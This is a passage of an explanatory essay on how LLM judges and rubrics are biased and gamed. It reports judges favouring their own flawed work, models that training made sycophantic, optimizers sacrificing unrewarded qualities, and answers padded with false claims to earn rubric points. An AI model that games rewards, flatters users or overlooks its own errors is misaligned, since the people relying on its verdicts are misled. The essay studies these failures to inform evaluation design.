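| GPT-oss-120B | 91% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

Most judges favored their own code. On the simple instructions, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly distinguishable from chance, and GPT-5's 1.47 was not one of them. Objective criteria therefore don't guarantee impartiality. Self-preference was clearest on code, where a criterion can be objective but hard to check by reading, such as whether a long program passes a test.

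The ratio is a poor way to compare how biased different judges are, because only a judge that is very good at catching unrelated models' mistakes can have a high one. GPT-5's ratio of 20 is therefore compatible with its accuracy of 97%. Since GPT-5 can't have passed more than 100% of its own failures, it wrongly passed at most 5% of unrelated models' failures. If it passed 2% of theirs and 40% of its own, for example, the ratio would be 20. A judge that passed half of unrelated models' failures could never have a ratio above 2, even if it passed all of its own.

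The ratio is also less certain than its reported range of 16.6 to 24.6 suggests, because Pombal and colleagues calculated that range as if all the test verdicts were independent. The 177 problems had 5,685 tests, about 32 per problem, and a judge that misreads a program will probably misjudge many of its tests. A few misread programs could account for much of the ratio.

GPT-5 might also miss its own errors without otherwise favoring itself. If it misunderstands a problem when writing the code, it may misunderstand it in the same way when judging. Pombal and colleagues checked a related explanation, that strong models make subtler mistakes which any judge would miss. They grouped the code by how often all twelve judges were right about it and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 or 15 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next. General difficulty is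 therefore an unlikely explanation, but the errors could still be hard for GPT-5 in particular. The cause may not matter to someone who relies on the verdicts, because the mistakes go undetected either way.

### Ten points on HealthBench

No program can check most HealthBench criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five judges from different families as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's score for a model differed from the reference, then subtracted that judge's average difference to correct for general leniency. Gemma 3 4B overrated its own answers by 10.9 points out of 100, and GPT-5 overrated its own by 4.6 points.

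The larger figure comes from the smallest and least accurate kind of judge in the study, and not all of it is self-preference. Several other judges, including two Qwen models, overrated the same Gemma answers by 3 to 5 points, and Gemma 3 4B underrated GPT-5's answers by 12.5. Weak judges seem to have trouble telling good medical answers from poor ones, so they give them more similar scores. GPT-5's 4.6 points are better evidence of self-preference, and a gap that size could change the order of leading models on a benchmark. But the reference is a panel of models, so GPT-5 may sometimes have been right when the panel was wrong.

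Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for those about accuracy. It was also stronger for criteria that deduct points for a mistake, where a judge favors itself by overlooking the mistake. On IFEval, a panel of judges reduced the bias, mainly because it included accurate judges, but did not eliminate it. More reasoning effort did not reduce the bias.

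Pombal and colleagues also compared grading formats on IFEval. Self-preference was much worse when the judge compared two answers directly than when it checked criteria, perhaps because a judge recognizes its own answer more easily next to another one. Checking criteria one at a time was not clearly better than giving a direct overall score. But the judge received the criteria in every format, either one at a time or as a full list, and the "overall score" was its own estimate of how many criteria the answer met. The experiment therefore shows how much the form of the verdict matters, but not whether having criteria reduces self-preference.

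### Why another experiment found none

Lin found no sign of self-preference in the Taiwanese exam experiment. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 both rated Sonnet's answers slightly higher than Luna's, and Luna did so by the larger margin. Luna gave Sonnet's answers an average of 0.886 and its own 0.874, while Sonnet gave its own answers 0.864 and Luna's 0.861.

For most questions, Lin's judges had an official answer to compare each response with, whereas Pombal's judges had to simulate code or assess a doctor's manner. Lin also compared average scores for all work, which is much less sensitive to bias than looking only at failures, as Pombal did. Suppose answers fail a tenth of the available points, and a judge wrongly passes 15% of these failures in its own work and 10% in other models' work. Pombal's ratio would be 1.5, but the average score would rise by only 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.005. A bias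 of that size could easily go unnoticed in Lin's figures. Lin also had just one model per family, so could not separate a judge's preference for its own work from other differences between the two models.

Official answers may well reduce self-preference, since they leave the judge less to decide. Testing this would require the same judges to grade the same work with and without official answers, and to count the judges' mistakes on failed work separately for each author.

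### Telling the judge who wrote the work

Judges in these experiments were not told who wrote the work, so any favoritism had to come from the work itself. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the work from the information about who made it. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences, 30 times over. The same models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other dimensions. The models wrote nothing, so writing style could not reveal which model made a selection. Their choices still differed enough for a simple classifier to identify the model about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

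Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings. This apparent bias largely reflected quality, because the models that rated themselves highly also tended to get high ratings from the others. After adjusting for quality and each judge's severity, and excluding two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings as one of two adjacent scores, the researchers found an average self-preference of 0.003 points. Individual judges differed widely, so this average doesn't show that each was impartial.

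The researchers then labeled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's. Half of the labels were false. Selections labeled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher on average, and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges rated work higher with the "own" label. Compared with their ratings without labels, most judges gave higher scores to work labeled as their own and lower scores to work labeled as another model's. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's, and Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for work labeled as its own.

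Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, graded on scales from 1 to 10 with a review form. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and novelty by 0.24, but it lowered feasibility by 0.12 and had no clear effect on expected effectiveness. The label therefore seems to do more than make a judge generous. It may evoke assumptions about what language models are good at, much as the name of a child's brother did for Quinn's teachers.

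Where the work appears in a conversation may affect a judge more than labels of this kind. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that stating the author had little effect on ratings of insecure code, but judges became much more lenient when the code appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. Developers create this situation when they let an agent check its own work at the end of a session. An easy precaution is to run the check in a fresh conversation without authorship information.

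All of Chae's judges had a rubric, so a rubric does not prevent the effect. But its dimensions were broad. "Originality" leaves a judge about as much freedom as the PCL-R's personality traits leave a psychologist, and narrower criteria like "no commas" might give different results.

### Telling the judge what the user thinks

Most evidence on sycophancy comes from models answering questions, not from models acting as judges. *Check My Work?* (2025) gave five models multiple-choice questions from simulated students. The models were more likely to answer correctly when the student mentioned the right answer and much less likely when the student mentioned a wrong one, mostly because they switched to the student's suggestion. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) tested models as tutors and found that GPT-5.2 gave in about 16% to 19% of the time when a student appealed to authority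 or feelings. How confident the student sounded made little difference.

A judge could be vulnerable in the same way if the prompt includes a remark such as "I think this is my best essay yet". It is unknown whether a rubric would protect it, because no published experiment appears to have tested the same judges with and without a rubric when they are given a user's opinion or the author's identity. Chae and colleagues varied the label but always supplied a rubric, and the tutoring experiments did not involve rubric grading.

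The experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could take answers that people have already established as good or bad, add a favorable opinion from the user, an unfavorable one or none, and have judges grade each version holistically, with broad criteria and with criteria they can check against the text. They would then measure how far the opinion moves the verdict under each kind of grading, separately for good and bad answers. If models resemble Murrie's experts, the opinion should have the least effect under the checkable criteria, but still some. Researchers would also need to test a judge that gets each criterion in a separate call with the user's opinion left out, since removing it from the prompt might help more than any rubric.

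## Does the choice of criteria bring in the view of whoever chose them?

Yes, because whoever chooses the criteria decides which qualities count. A judge can then apply every criterion correctly, treat all authors alike, and still produce a one-sided score. Psychologists first studied this in people who already had a favorite candidate.

### Fitting the criteria to a favorite

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to evaluate a man or a woman applying to be a police chief. The applicant was either streetwise or well educated. Participants rated a quality as more important for the job when the man had it, though they did not think he was tougher or better educated than a woman with the same description. In another experiment, participants committed to how important each quality was before they learned the applicant's sex, and the preference for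 the man disappeared.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, had found much the same in six studies of hiring and college admissions. Participants gave more weight to whichever qualifications their preferred candidate had. They did this with both race and sex, whether they favored their own group or another. Because they could give a respectable reason for each choice, they could seem unbiased even to themselves.

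The police chief result has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, including Uhlmann, repeated the experiment with a larger sample and registered their predictions in advance. The applicant's sex had no overall effect on which criteria participants considered important. Male evaluators slightly preferred the woman, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to prefer the man.

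Attitudes may have changed in 15 years, and some participants may have guessed what the experiment was about, since those who had taken part in similar studies tended to favor women. Participants who considered themselves especially objective did fit the criteria to a candidate, but in favor of the woman. This is only weak evidence that people still fit criteria to a candidate, because it comes from one subgroup in one study.

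The replication did not include the commitment experiment. The better evidence for committing early comes from a large study by Charles Ebersole (2019), which Tierney and colleagues reanalyzed. Parents and people who expected to have children read about research comparing day care with care at home. One study had randomly assigned children to day care or home care, and another had matched similar children statistically. Participants thought less of a method when its result contradicted what they already believed. This bias disappeared among those who had said which method was more valid before seeing the results.

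Choosing criteria early may not be enough if nobody has decided how to weigh them. In a newer hiring experiment, Barron, Ditlmann and colleagues (2025, *Explicit and Implicit Belief-Based Gender Discrimination*) found that some people discriminated against women only when their choices revealed little about their beliefs. In a summary, *How can we detect hidden forms of gender discrimination?*, they suggest that employers decide how to weigh the criteria against each other before receiving any information about the candidates. A rubric with fixed weights does this, unlike a list of criteria followed by one overall rating.

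Model judges can also commit to criteria before judging, as in Andrade and colleagues' two-step method. But the criteria can still favor one conclusion, because they reflect their writer's idea of what matters.

### One business plan, two lists

Suppose a founder and a skeptical investor each write three criteria for judging business plans, and a judge correctly scores two plans from 1 to 5 on all six.

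| Criterion | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | 5 | 3 |
| Market size | 4 | 3 |
| Enthusiasm | 4 | 2 |
| **Mean on the founder's list** | **4.3** | **2.7** |
| Unit costs | 2 | 4 |
| Customer retention | 2 | 4 |
| Response to rivals | 3 | 4 |
| **Mean on the skeptic's list** | **2.3** | **4.0** |
| **Mean of all six** | **3.3** | **3.3** |

Plan A scores excellently on the founder's list and poorly on the skeptic's. None of the tests in the previous sections would reveal a problem with either score. The judge follows its criteria, favors no author and would give the same scores tomorrow, and twenty equally careful judges would agree with it. Correcting for severity wouldn't help either, because the two lists rank the plans in opposite orders, and adding the same number of points to every plan wouldn't change their ranking.

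Combining the lists doesn't produce a neutral answer. If the founder's criteria have a total weight of w and the skeptic's have 1 − w, plan A scores

$$4.33\,w + 2.33\,(1-w) = 2.33 + 2w$$

Whoever chooses w can give plan A any score from 2.33 to 4.33. Plan B's score is 4 − 1.33w, so A wins if w is above one half and B wins if it is below. The weights decide the winner here because the two plans are strong in opposite areas. Dawes's finding that weights usually matter little holds when the qualities tend to go together or are at least unrelated.

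Which list is better depends on what the score is for. A bank considering a loan has good reason to care about unit costs, while the jury of a student ideas contest may care more about vision. The bank could also test its criteria by keeping the scores and later checking which criteria predicted repayment, just as Burgess could compare his 21 facts with what parolees went on to do. For many of the things language models write, such as a reply to someone who has just fallen out with a friend, no later result would show which criteria were right. Whoever writes a rubric for those replies has to decide what a good friend, or a good assistant, would say.

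The source of the criteria partly determines how much freedom a rubric's author has. In their survey, Chen and colleagues group criteria by whether they come from the task, from answers that models have already given, or from outside knowledge such as statutes or professional guidelines. If a user asks for fewer than 500 words, the criterion follows from the request. If a criterion comes from a professional guideline, the body that wrote the guideline made the choice. But Chen and colleagues also include criteria for things that users expect and never mention. The rubric's author has to guess these, and all six criteria in the example are of this kind.

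### When a supportive rubric rewards agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, is the best experiment on what happens when a model does the guessing. It counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, so endorsing a correct claim doesn't count.

The researchers started from 3,602 values, such as empathy and mentorship, derived from a catalog of the values that AI models had expressed in 308,210 real conversations. They used an automated search to look for values that would lead a judge to prefer sycophantic answers, and kept 20 that differed in meaning. They then prompted Claude Opus to write a rubric for judging answers on each value, without mentioning sycophancy in the prompt.

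Some of the rubrics still rewarded deferring to the user. The supportiveness rubric gave credit to answers that "validate their views" and penalized those that "challenge the user's position". The user-centricity rubric rewarded treating the user as the authority on their own situation, and the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". These rubrics reflect one reading of the values among several. A supportive mentor, for example, might well warn someone that their business is about to run out of money. Claude chose its reading before seeing any answers, so committing to the criteria early could not have prevented the problem.

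Each value also had a second rubric, which prioritized its conceptual opposite. The researchers call the pair "emphasized" and "suppressed". They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, in 40 separate runs, one for each rubric. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and used GRPO, the algorithm from Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, with prompts from a pool of 30,823. A judge using the run's rubric supplied the reward.

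Every trained model then answered the same 3,328 test messages, written to encourage agreement. A separate grader judged the answers using notes on whether each user's claim was valid, without seeing the training rubric. In two checks, it matched human labels about 92% and 93% of the time. The table shows how far the emphasized models exceeded the suppressed ones, on average, as training went on.

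| Training step | Gap in inappropriate agreement | Gap in agreeableness (scale of 0 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 points | 0.02 |
| 250 | 1.07 points | 0.05 |
| 500 | 1.66 points | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 2.95 points | 0.17 |

By the end, the models trained with emphasized rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained with suppressed rubrics. The emphasized model was more sycophantic in all 20 pairs. The gap was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points, and was 3.97 points for social harmony. Training with a judge that promoted no particular value produced a rate of 37.89%, so about two-thirds of the average gap came from the emphasized rubrics raising the rate and the rest from the suppressed ones lowering it.

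### How far the result goes

Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked the 20 values because judges promoting them already tended to prefer sycophantic answers. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values chosen at random, the gaps went in both directions. So the experiment doesn't show that putting values in a rubric generally makes a model sycophantic, or how often this happens by accident in real training.

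The selection alone does not explain the result, though. The search chose values by what judges preferred, before any of the 40 models had been trained, and the models might not have learned that preference. If each of the 20 gaps had been equally likely to go either way, all of them would have favored the emphasized rubric about once in a million tries. The runs shared a starting model and training data, so the gaps were not fully independent and that figure is only rough, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

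The effect is small. The gap of 2.95 percentage points is about 98 answers out of 3,328, and even the suppressed models agreed inappropriately with more than a third of the messages. Most of that agreement must come from something other than the choice of rubric, probably what Llama had learned before the experiment. The gap was still growing when training stopped, and nobody knows whether it would have continued to grow. A larger model or a different training algorithm might also give a different result.

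A lower rate isn't always better, either. The test messages contained claims that were false, disputed or impossible to verify, but none that were correct. The measure doesn't count unjustified disagreement as a failure, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect result. A rubric that rewards the opposite of supportiveness might push a model toward this behavior, and the test would record the change as an improvement.

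### Criteria learned from people

Sun and colleagues took their criteria from human preferences, which avoids relying on a model's reading of a word like "supportive". But the criteria then depend on who the people are and what they were asked to do.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured this in three well-known datasets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful reply to messages they had written themselves. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, a project designed to study diverse values, annotators from five countries compared answers. For each dataset, the researchers took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable.

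| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Wrong claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is reasonable, since people should prefer an answer that agrees with a true statement. The last row is more worrying, because criteria learned from Chatbot Arena could easily include siding with a user who is wrong about a quarrel, while criteria learned from Community Alignment probably wouldn't. The datasets also contain different questions and answers, so the figures don't isolate the effect of who the raters were. But a developer who learns a rubric from one of these datasets also adopts its raters' views.

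Experts have views too, and researchers often treat experts' lists of criteria as the standard. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole (2026) had Qwen3-14B write rubrics for HealthBench conversations and for a set of 101 research questions. When the model worked from the question alone, its rubrics had little in common with the human ones. Showing it human rubrics for similar questions made its rubrics much closer to the human ones.

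Dhole's measures count a generated criterion as a "hallucination" if it doesn't closely match anything on the human list. That makes sense for testing whether a model can imitate human authors, but the label also covers sensible criteria that the human author never thought of. Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria, so if patients care about something physicians tend to overlook, a model that included it would score lower.

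### Criteria that change during grading

The studies of hiring suggest that people should settle their criteria before they see the work. People who grade model output find this hard. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners use a tool that helped them write criteria and check whether automatic graders agreed with their own grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the output, but grading also showed them what their criteria should have been, so they added new ones and reinterpreted old ones as they graded. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift".

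Some of this is learning, because no preset list can cover everything, as Sadler argued. Ebersole's participants may also have been partly reasonable, since a very surprising result is weak evidence that the study's method was flawed. Tierney and colleagues acknowledge that judging new evidence in light of earlier beliefs can be rational.

When a grader adds a criterion partway through grading, it matters whether they apply it to every answer. Suppose a grader reads an answer with a made-up reference and adds a criterion against made-up references. If they also recheck the answers already graded, the rubric has improved. If they add the criterion only when an answer they dislike has a made-up reference, it is an excuse to mark that answer down, even though the wording is identical.

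If graders draft the rubric on one set of answers and finalize it before grading a different set, they can learn from the first set without tailoring the criteria to the answers they grade. Shen and colleagues' method works roughly like this, but the rubric can still pick up a bias from the sample answers. If all of them come from models that flatter the user, for example, the criteria may never address flattery.

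Small changes to a rubric's wording can also bias a judge. *When Rubrics Backfire* found that natural-looking edits could pass the usual validation and still shift a judge's preferences on cases the validation didn't cover, lowering its accuracy there by up to 27.9%. Models trained on the judge's verdicts then picked up the bias.

### Can the user's opinion change the rubric?

A founder who asks a chatbot to assess "my startup, which I'm really proud of" may get a rubric closer to one the founder would write than to one a skeptic would write. The chatbot could then favor the startup without inflating any scores. This would be harder to notice than ordinary flattery, because every verdict would be correct when checked against the startup's plan.

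Researchers don't yet seem to have tested directly whether changing only the user's opinion changes the criteria a model writes. The nearest evidence is about how models answer users. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which a user's opinion could override a model's learned knowledge, whether or not the user claimed to be an expert. First-person opinions had more influence than opinions attributed to someone else. If this carries over to writing criteria, "I think this plan is strong" should bias a rubric more than "the author thinks this plan is strong".

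The Meta researchers also tested 14 models with a one-paragraph description of the user directly before the user's message. When the description matched the person the message was written for, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points on average. It rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message. The effect fell to 3.87 points when a long, unrelated conversation about science and mathematics separated the description from the message.

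This makes it plausible that a user's profile could influence a rubric, but doesn't show that it does. The models were replying to people, which may make them more polite than they would be when writing a list of criteria. The profiles also described who imaginary users were, which is a different kind of information from a user's hope for a good grade.

A direct test could borrow from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes a scale for how far an evaluation moves toward a user's stated preference, compared with a generic evaluation. Researchers could ask a model for a business plan rubric, with the user proud of the plan in one request, doubtful about it in another, and expressing no opinion in a third. A separate judge that never sees the requests would then score the same set of plans with each rubric, so any consistent difference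 in the scores would have to come from the criteria.

The requests would need careful wording, because some changes to a rubric are legitimate. If the user mentions that the plan is for a student contest, the model should put more weight on ideas and less on unit costs, because this is information about the purpose of the assessment. If the user only says they are proud of the plan, the criteria should stay the same.

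### Criteria that people can dispute

Defenders of rubrics can reply that holistic judgments have the same problem, but that it is harder to see. A judge that gives a business plan 4 out of 5 has also decided how much vision and unit costs matter, but the score doesn't show how much weight each received. Dhole points out that a single score rarely explains what is wrong with an answer or which requirements it missed. Chen and colleagues treat making the basis of a judgment explicit as part of what defines a rubric.

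This is a good reply, and the Meta experiment supports it. Anyone who read the social harmony rubric would have seen the instruction to avoid correcting users who are factually wrong, and could have deleted it before training began. If the developers had only told a judge to prefer answers that promote social harmony, the judge might still have favored answers that left users' errors uncorrected. With no written instruction to delete, the developers could have found the problem only by studying many verdicts.

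Being able to inspect a rubric is useful only if someone does it. A person can read 20 rubrics in an afternoon, but HealthBench has tens of thousands of criteria, and systems that write a new rubric for every question can produce far more. It is also easier to spot a criterion that rewards flattery than to notice that a criterion is missing. A reader of the founder's list will notice that it omits unit costs only if they already know that unit costs matter. Zhang and colleagues' tests of generated rubrics suggest that such omissions are common.

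The most practical way to find them is to ask someone who would prefer a different result. The founder and the skeptic could each write a list of criteria before either sees the scores, and the judge could report a score for each list. Plan A would get 4.3 and 2.3. Those two numbers are more useful to a reader than the average of 3.3, which makes the plan look mediocre at everything.

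## Why would optimising against a rubric lead to gaming?

The founder's and the skeptic's rubrics gave different scores to the same two business plans, but the plans didn't change. When developers use the score as a training reward, the work changes too, because the model learns to produce whatever scores well. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. The psychologist Donald Campbell added that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

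Neither observation explains when gaming is worthwhile or how much harm it does. Economists and computer scientists have built simple models that do, though their assumptions only partly fit rubrics.

### Paying for what can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying American teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

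Holmstrom and Milgrom's clearest example is a homeowner who wants a contractor to work carefully and finish on time. She can measure how punctual he is but not how careful, and a careless job is worth nothing to her. Suppose the contractor is content to work eight hours a day without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them. On a fixed wage, he will split his hours between care and speed as she asks. If she adds even a small bonus for speed, every hour of care costs him money, so he spends all his time on speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus in this case is zero.

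In less extreme cases, the best bonus depends on how much the tasks compete. If the measurement is exact and the worker does some of both tasks, it is

$$\text{bonus} = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is the rate at which work on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which work on the unmeasured task raises the cost of doing more of it. If B₁ and B₂ are both 10, the best bonus is 5 when the ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, and zero when the ratio is 1. If work on one task makes the other easier, so that the ratio is −0.5, the bonus should rise to 15.

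Qualities of a language model's answer can compete, even though the model has no working hours to divide. Listing every possible complication makes medical advice harder to follow, so a rubric that rewards only completeness may make the advice less readable. A decisive tone also leaves less room to express doubt. Other qualities support each other. A model that identifies the illness correctly is more likely to suggest the right treatment, so rewarding the diagnosis should improve the treatment too. Like the contractor on a fixed wage, a model that has learned from human writing already has some good habits that nobody rewards, and further training can erode them.

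### What happens to omitted qualities

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a reward that covers only some of the qualities people value, when limited resources force trade-offs between those qualities. An optimizer can lower any omitted quality that is still above its minimum and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded one. If the optimization settles, it therefore settles where every omitted quality is at its minimum.

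One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The table shows one possible path, where the two rewarded qualities stay equal to each other, as do the two omitted ones.

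| Each rewarded quality | Each omitted quality | Rewarded total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising helps at first because the rewarded qualities start low and are easy to improve. The last step adds only 0.14 to the rewarded total but subtracts 2 from the omitted qualities. The loss in this example is limited because the omitted qualities can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted quality can fall far enough and further trade-offs eventually stop being worthwhile.

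The proof assumes that the reward function never changes, that the reward always rises with more of a rewarded quality, and that the optimizer makes the reward as high as possible. A rubric of yes-or-no criteria breaks the second assumption, because an answer can meet each criterion only once. A model with full marks therefore gains nothing by sacrificing qualities the rubric leaves out. But models often score far below full marks, as Google's AI Overviews did with 38% of the available HealthBench points, and those models can still gain from that sacrifice. The resource limit is also looser for text, because a model can often add a sentence without deleting another, although readers will only read so much.

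The theory also suggests two remedies. The first is to make the optimizer keep the omitted qualities constant, so that every gain in reward is a real gain, but this requires someone to know what those qualities are. The second is for people to keep revising the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the moment. This works in the model if the optimizer doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly enough for people to keep up.

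Including the real goal in the reward does not always prevent gaming. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one, which brings a large reward followed by a very long period without any. If the reward at the intermediate goal is even a twentieth as large, the agent gets a higher average reward by staying there forever. Many rubric criteria describe intermediate goals like this. For example, an assistant that earns points each turn for asking a clarifying question might keep asking and never answer. The problem is less likely when a judge grades a single answer once.

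### When honest work pays

Aiming at a score can also make people do better work. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) work out when it does in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their classroom example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework, and the teacher sees only the test and homework marks. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark.

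Cheating and copying are each the quickest way to raise one mark, but the student may still prefer to study. If the two marks count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating adds 1.5. If the test counts for 80% of the grade, an hour of cheating adds 2.4 points and becomes the better choice. Studying is the better choice as long as each mark counts for less than two-thirds of the grade.

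If cheating and copying added 5 points an hour, no choice of weights would help, because at least one of them would always add 2.5 or more to the grade. The general condition for studying to be worthwhile under some weighting is

$$\frac{\text{test points from studying}}{\text{test points from cheating}} + \frac{\text{homework points from studying}}{\text{homework points from copying}} \ge 1$$

where all four quantities are points per hour. The left side is the number of dishonest hours that would replace one hour of studying. At 3 points an hour it is 2/3 + 2/3, or about 1.33. At 5 points it is 0.8, so a student who cheats and copies gets the same marks with time to spare.

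Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if any scoring rule in which better marks never lower the grade can make honest effort the best choice, a weighted sum can too. So if gaming is the better choice under every set of weights, a more complex formula won't help. The teacher has to change the assignments or make cheating harder.

The result is encouraging for rubrics, because knowledge usually helps an answer meet many criteria at once, while a trick may help with only one. But some tricks work on every criterion. If a confident tone made a judge more generous throughout, it would be like cheating that adds 2.5 points to the test and the homework together, and no weighting of the two could make studying the better choice. A strong halo effect makes such tricks more likely.

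Hiding the rubric is unlikely to help much. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that information about a scoring rule leaks through its decisions. A model in training receives scores for many thousands of its own answers, so it can drift toward whatever scores well without seeing the criteria. Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof assumes, however, that the student knows exactly how effort turns into marks. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the theory to people who only partly understand the rule, which is closer to a model's situation early in training.

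### Nine things to include and one to avoid

Suppose a medical rubric has nine presence criteria, such as "gives a dose" and "names a side effect", and one absence criterion, "contains no false claims", each worth a tenth of the score. A short, correct answer meets six presence criteria and the absence criterion, so it scores 0.7. A longer version adds the three missing items, but two of them are false. It meets all nine presence criteria and fails only the absence criterion, so it scores 0.9.

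| Treatment of the absence criterion | Short, correct answer | Long answer with two false claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7/10 = 0.70 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 3 points | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| 5 points | 11/14 ≈ 0.79 | 9/14 ≈ 0.64 |
| Gate: failing it sets the score to zero | 0.70 | 0 |

An answer that added only the true item would have scored 0.8. The first false claim gains a point for its presence criterion but loses the point for accuracy, so the score stays the same. The second gains a point and loses none, because an answer can fail a yes-or-no criterion only once. Splitting the absence criterion into several, one for each kind of error, would make later mistakes lose points too.

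Requiring the correct dose and a real side effect in the presence criteria would also help. The long answer would then meet only seven of the nine and score 0.7, so the model would score highest by adding only the true item. The incentive to make things up comes from criteria that reward an answer for mentioning a topic, whether or not its claims about that topic are correct.

If the penalty is above 3 points, the short answer outscores the long one, but a heavy penalty rewards saying very little. Above 9 points, a blank page outscores the long answer. That may be right if the false claims are dangerous, but not if they are trivial.

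A gate depends on the judge noticing errors. If the judge misses the false claims, the long answer gets full marks, so a judge that catches them a quarter of the time gives it an average score of 0.75, more than the short answer's 0.7. The gate favors the short answer only if the judge catches the errors more than 30% of the time, and most of the judges that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback about student programs fell below that. A gate can also stall training, because if every answer to a question contains a false claim and scores zero, there are no differences in score for GRPO to learn from.

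Law exams show why examiners may want to decide in advance which errors should fail an answer. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a language model graded three model-written judgments, using the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, whereas the committee had given them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl recommends setting such a rule, but nobody has tested whether it would have caught these errors.

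### Checklists and expert doctors

Medical schools often test students by having them examine actors who play patients, while an examiner ticks off a checklist. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared students, residents and experienced doctors in two psychiatric interviews of this kind. The experienced doctors got higher overall ratings than the others but lower checklist scores. This is probably because experts go straight to the questions that distinguish one diagnosis from another and skip the rest, while a checklist gives credit for asking everything.

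Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. In 2019, Wood and Pugh analyzed 27 exam stations taken by residents in their first four years of training. Checklist scores and overall ratings rose equally with experience at 13 stations, and ratings rose while checklist scores did not at only one. All the participants were residents, so the study could not test whether the result holds for experienced doctors. A review found an average correlation of 0.76 between the two kinds of score across 16 comparisons in simulated clinical exams. Examiners agreed about equally well on both, though overall ratings were more consistent from one station to the next.

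How easily a checklist can be gamed depends largely on what it contains. In *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists*, Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues (2014) had four clinicians go through six checklists of about 20 items and pick out the items that help to decide between competing diagnoses. In an exam for 155 medical students, the shorter lists separated strong students from weak ones better, with an average item discrimination of 0.42 instead of 0.28. The actors playing the patients also filled them in more accurately. The scores would generalize to other cases about as well as before (0.533 versus 0.504). The researchers conclude that students can complete thoroughness items without thinking, so those items are a poor measure of clinical reasoning.

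The scores would have been misleading even if none of these participants had tried to game them. But a student who expects a long checklist has a good reason to ask every question on it, and training a model on one would similarly reward it for covering every item.

### Writing for the grader

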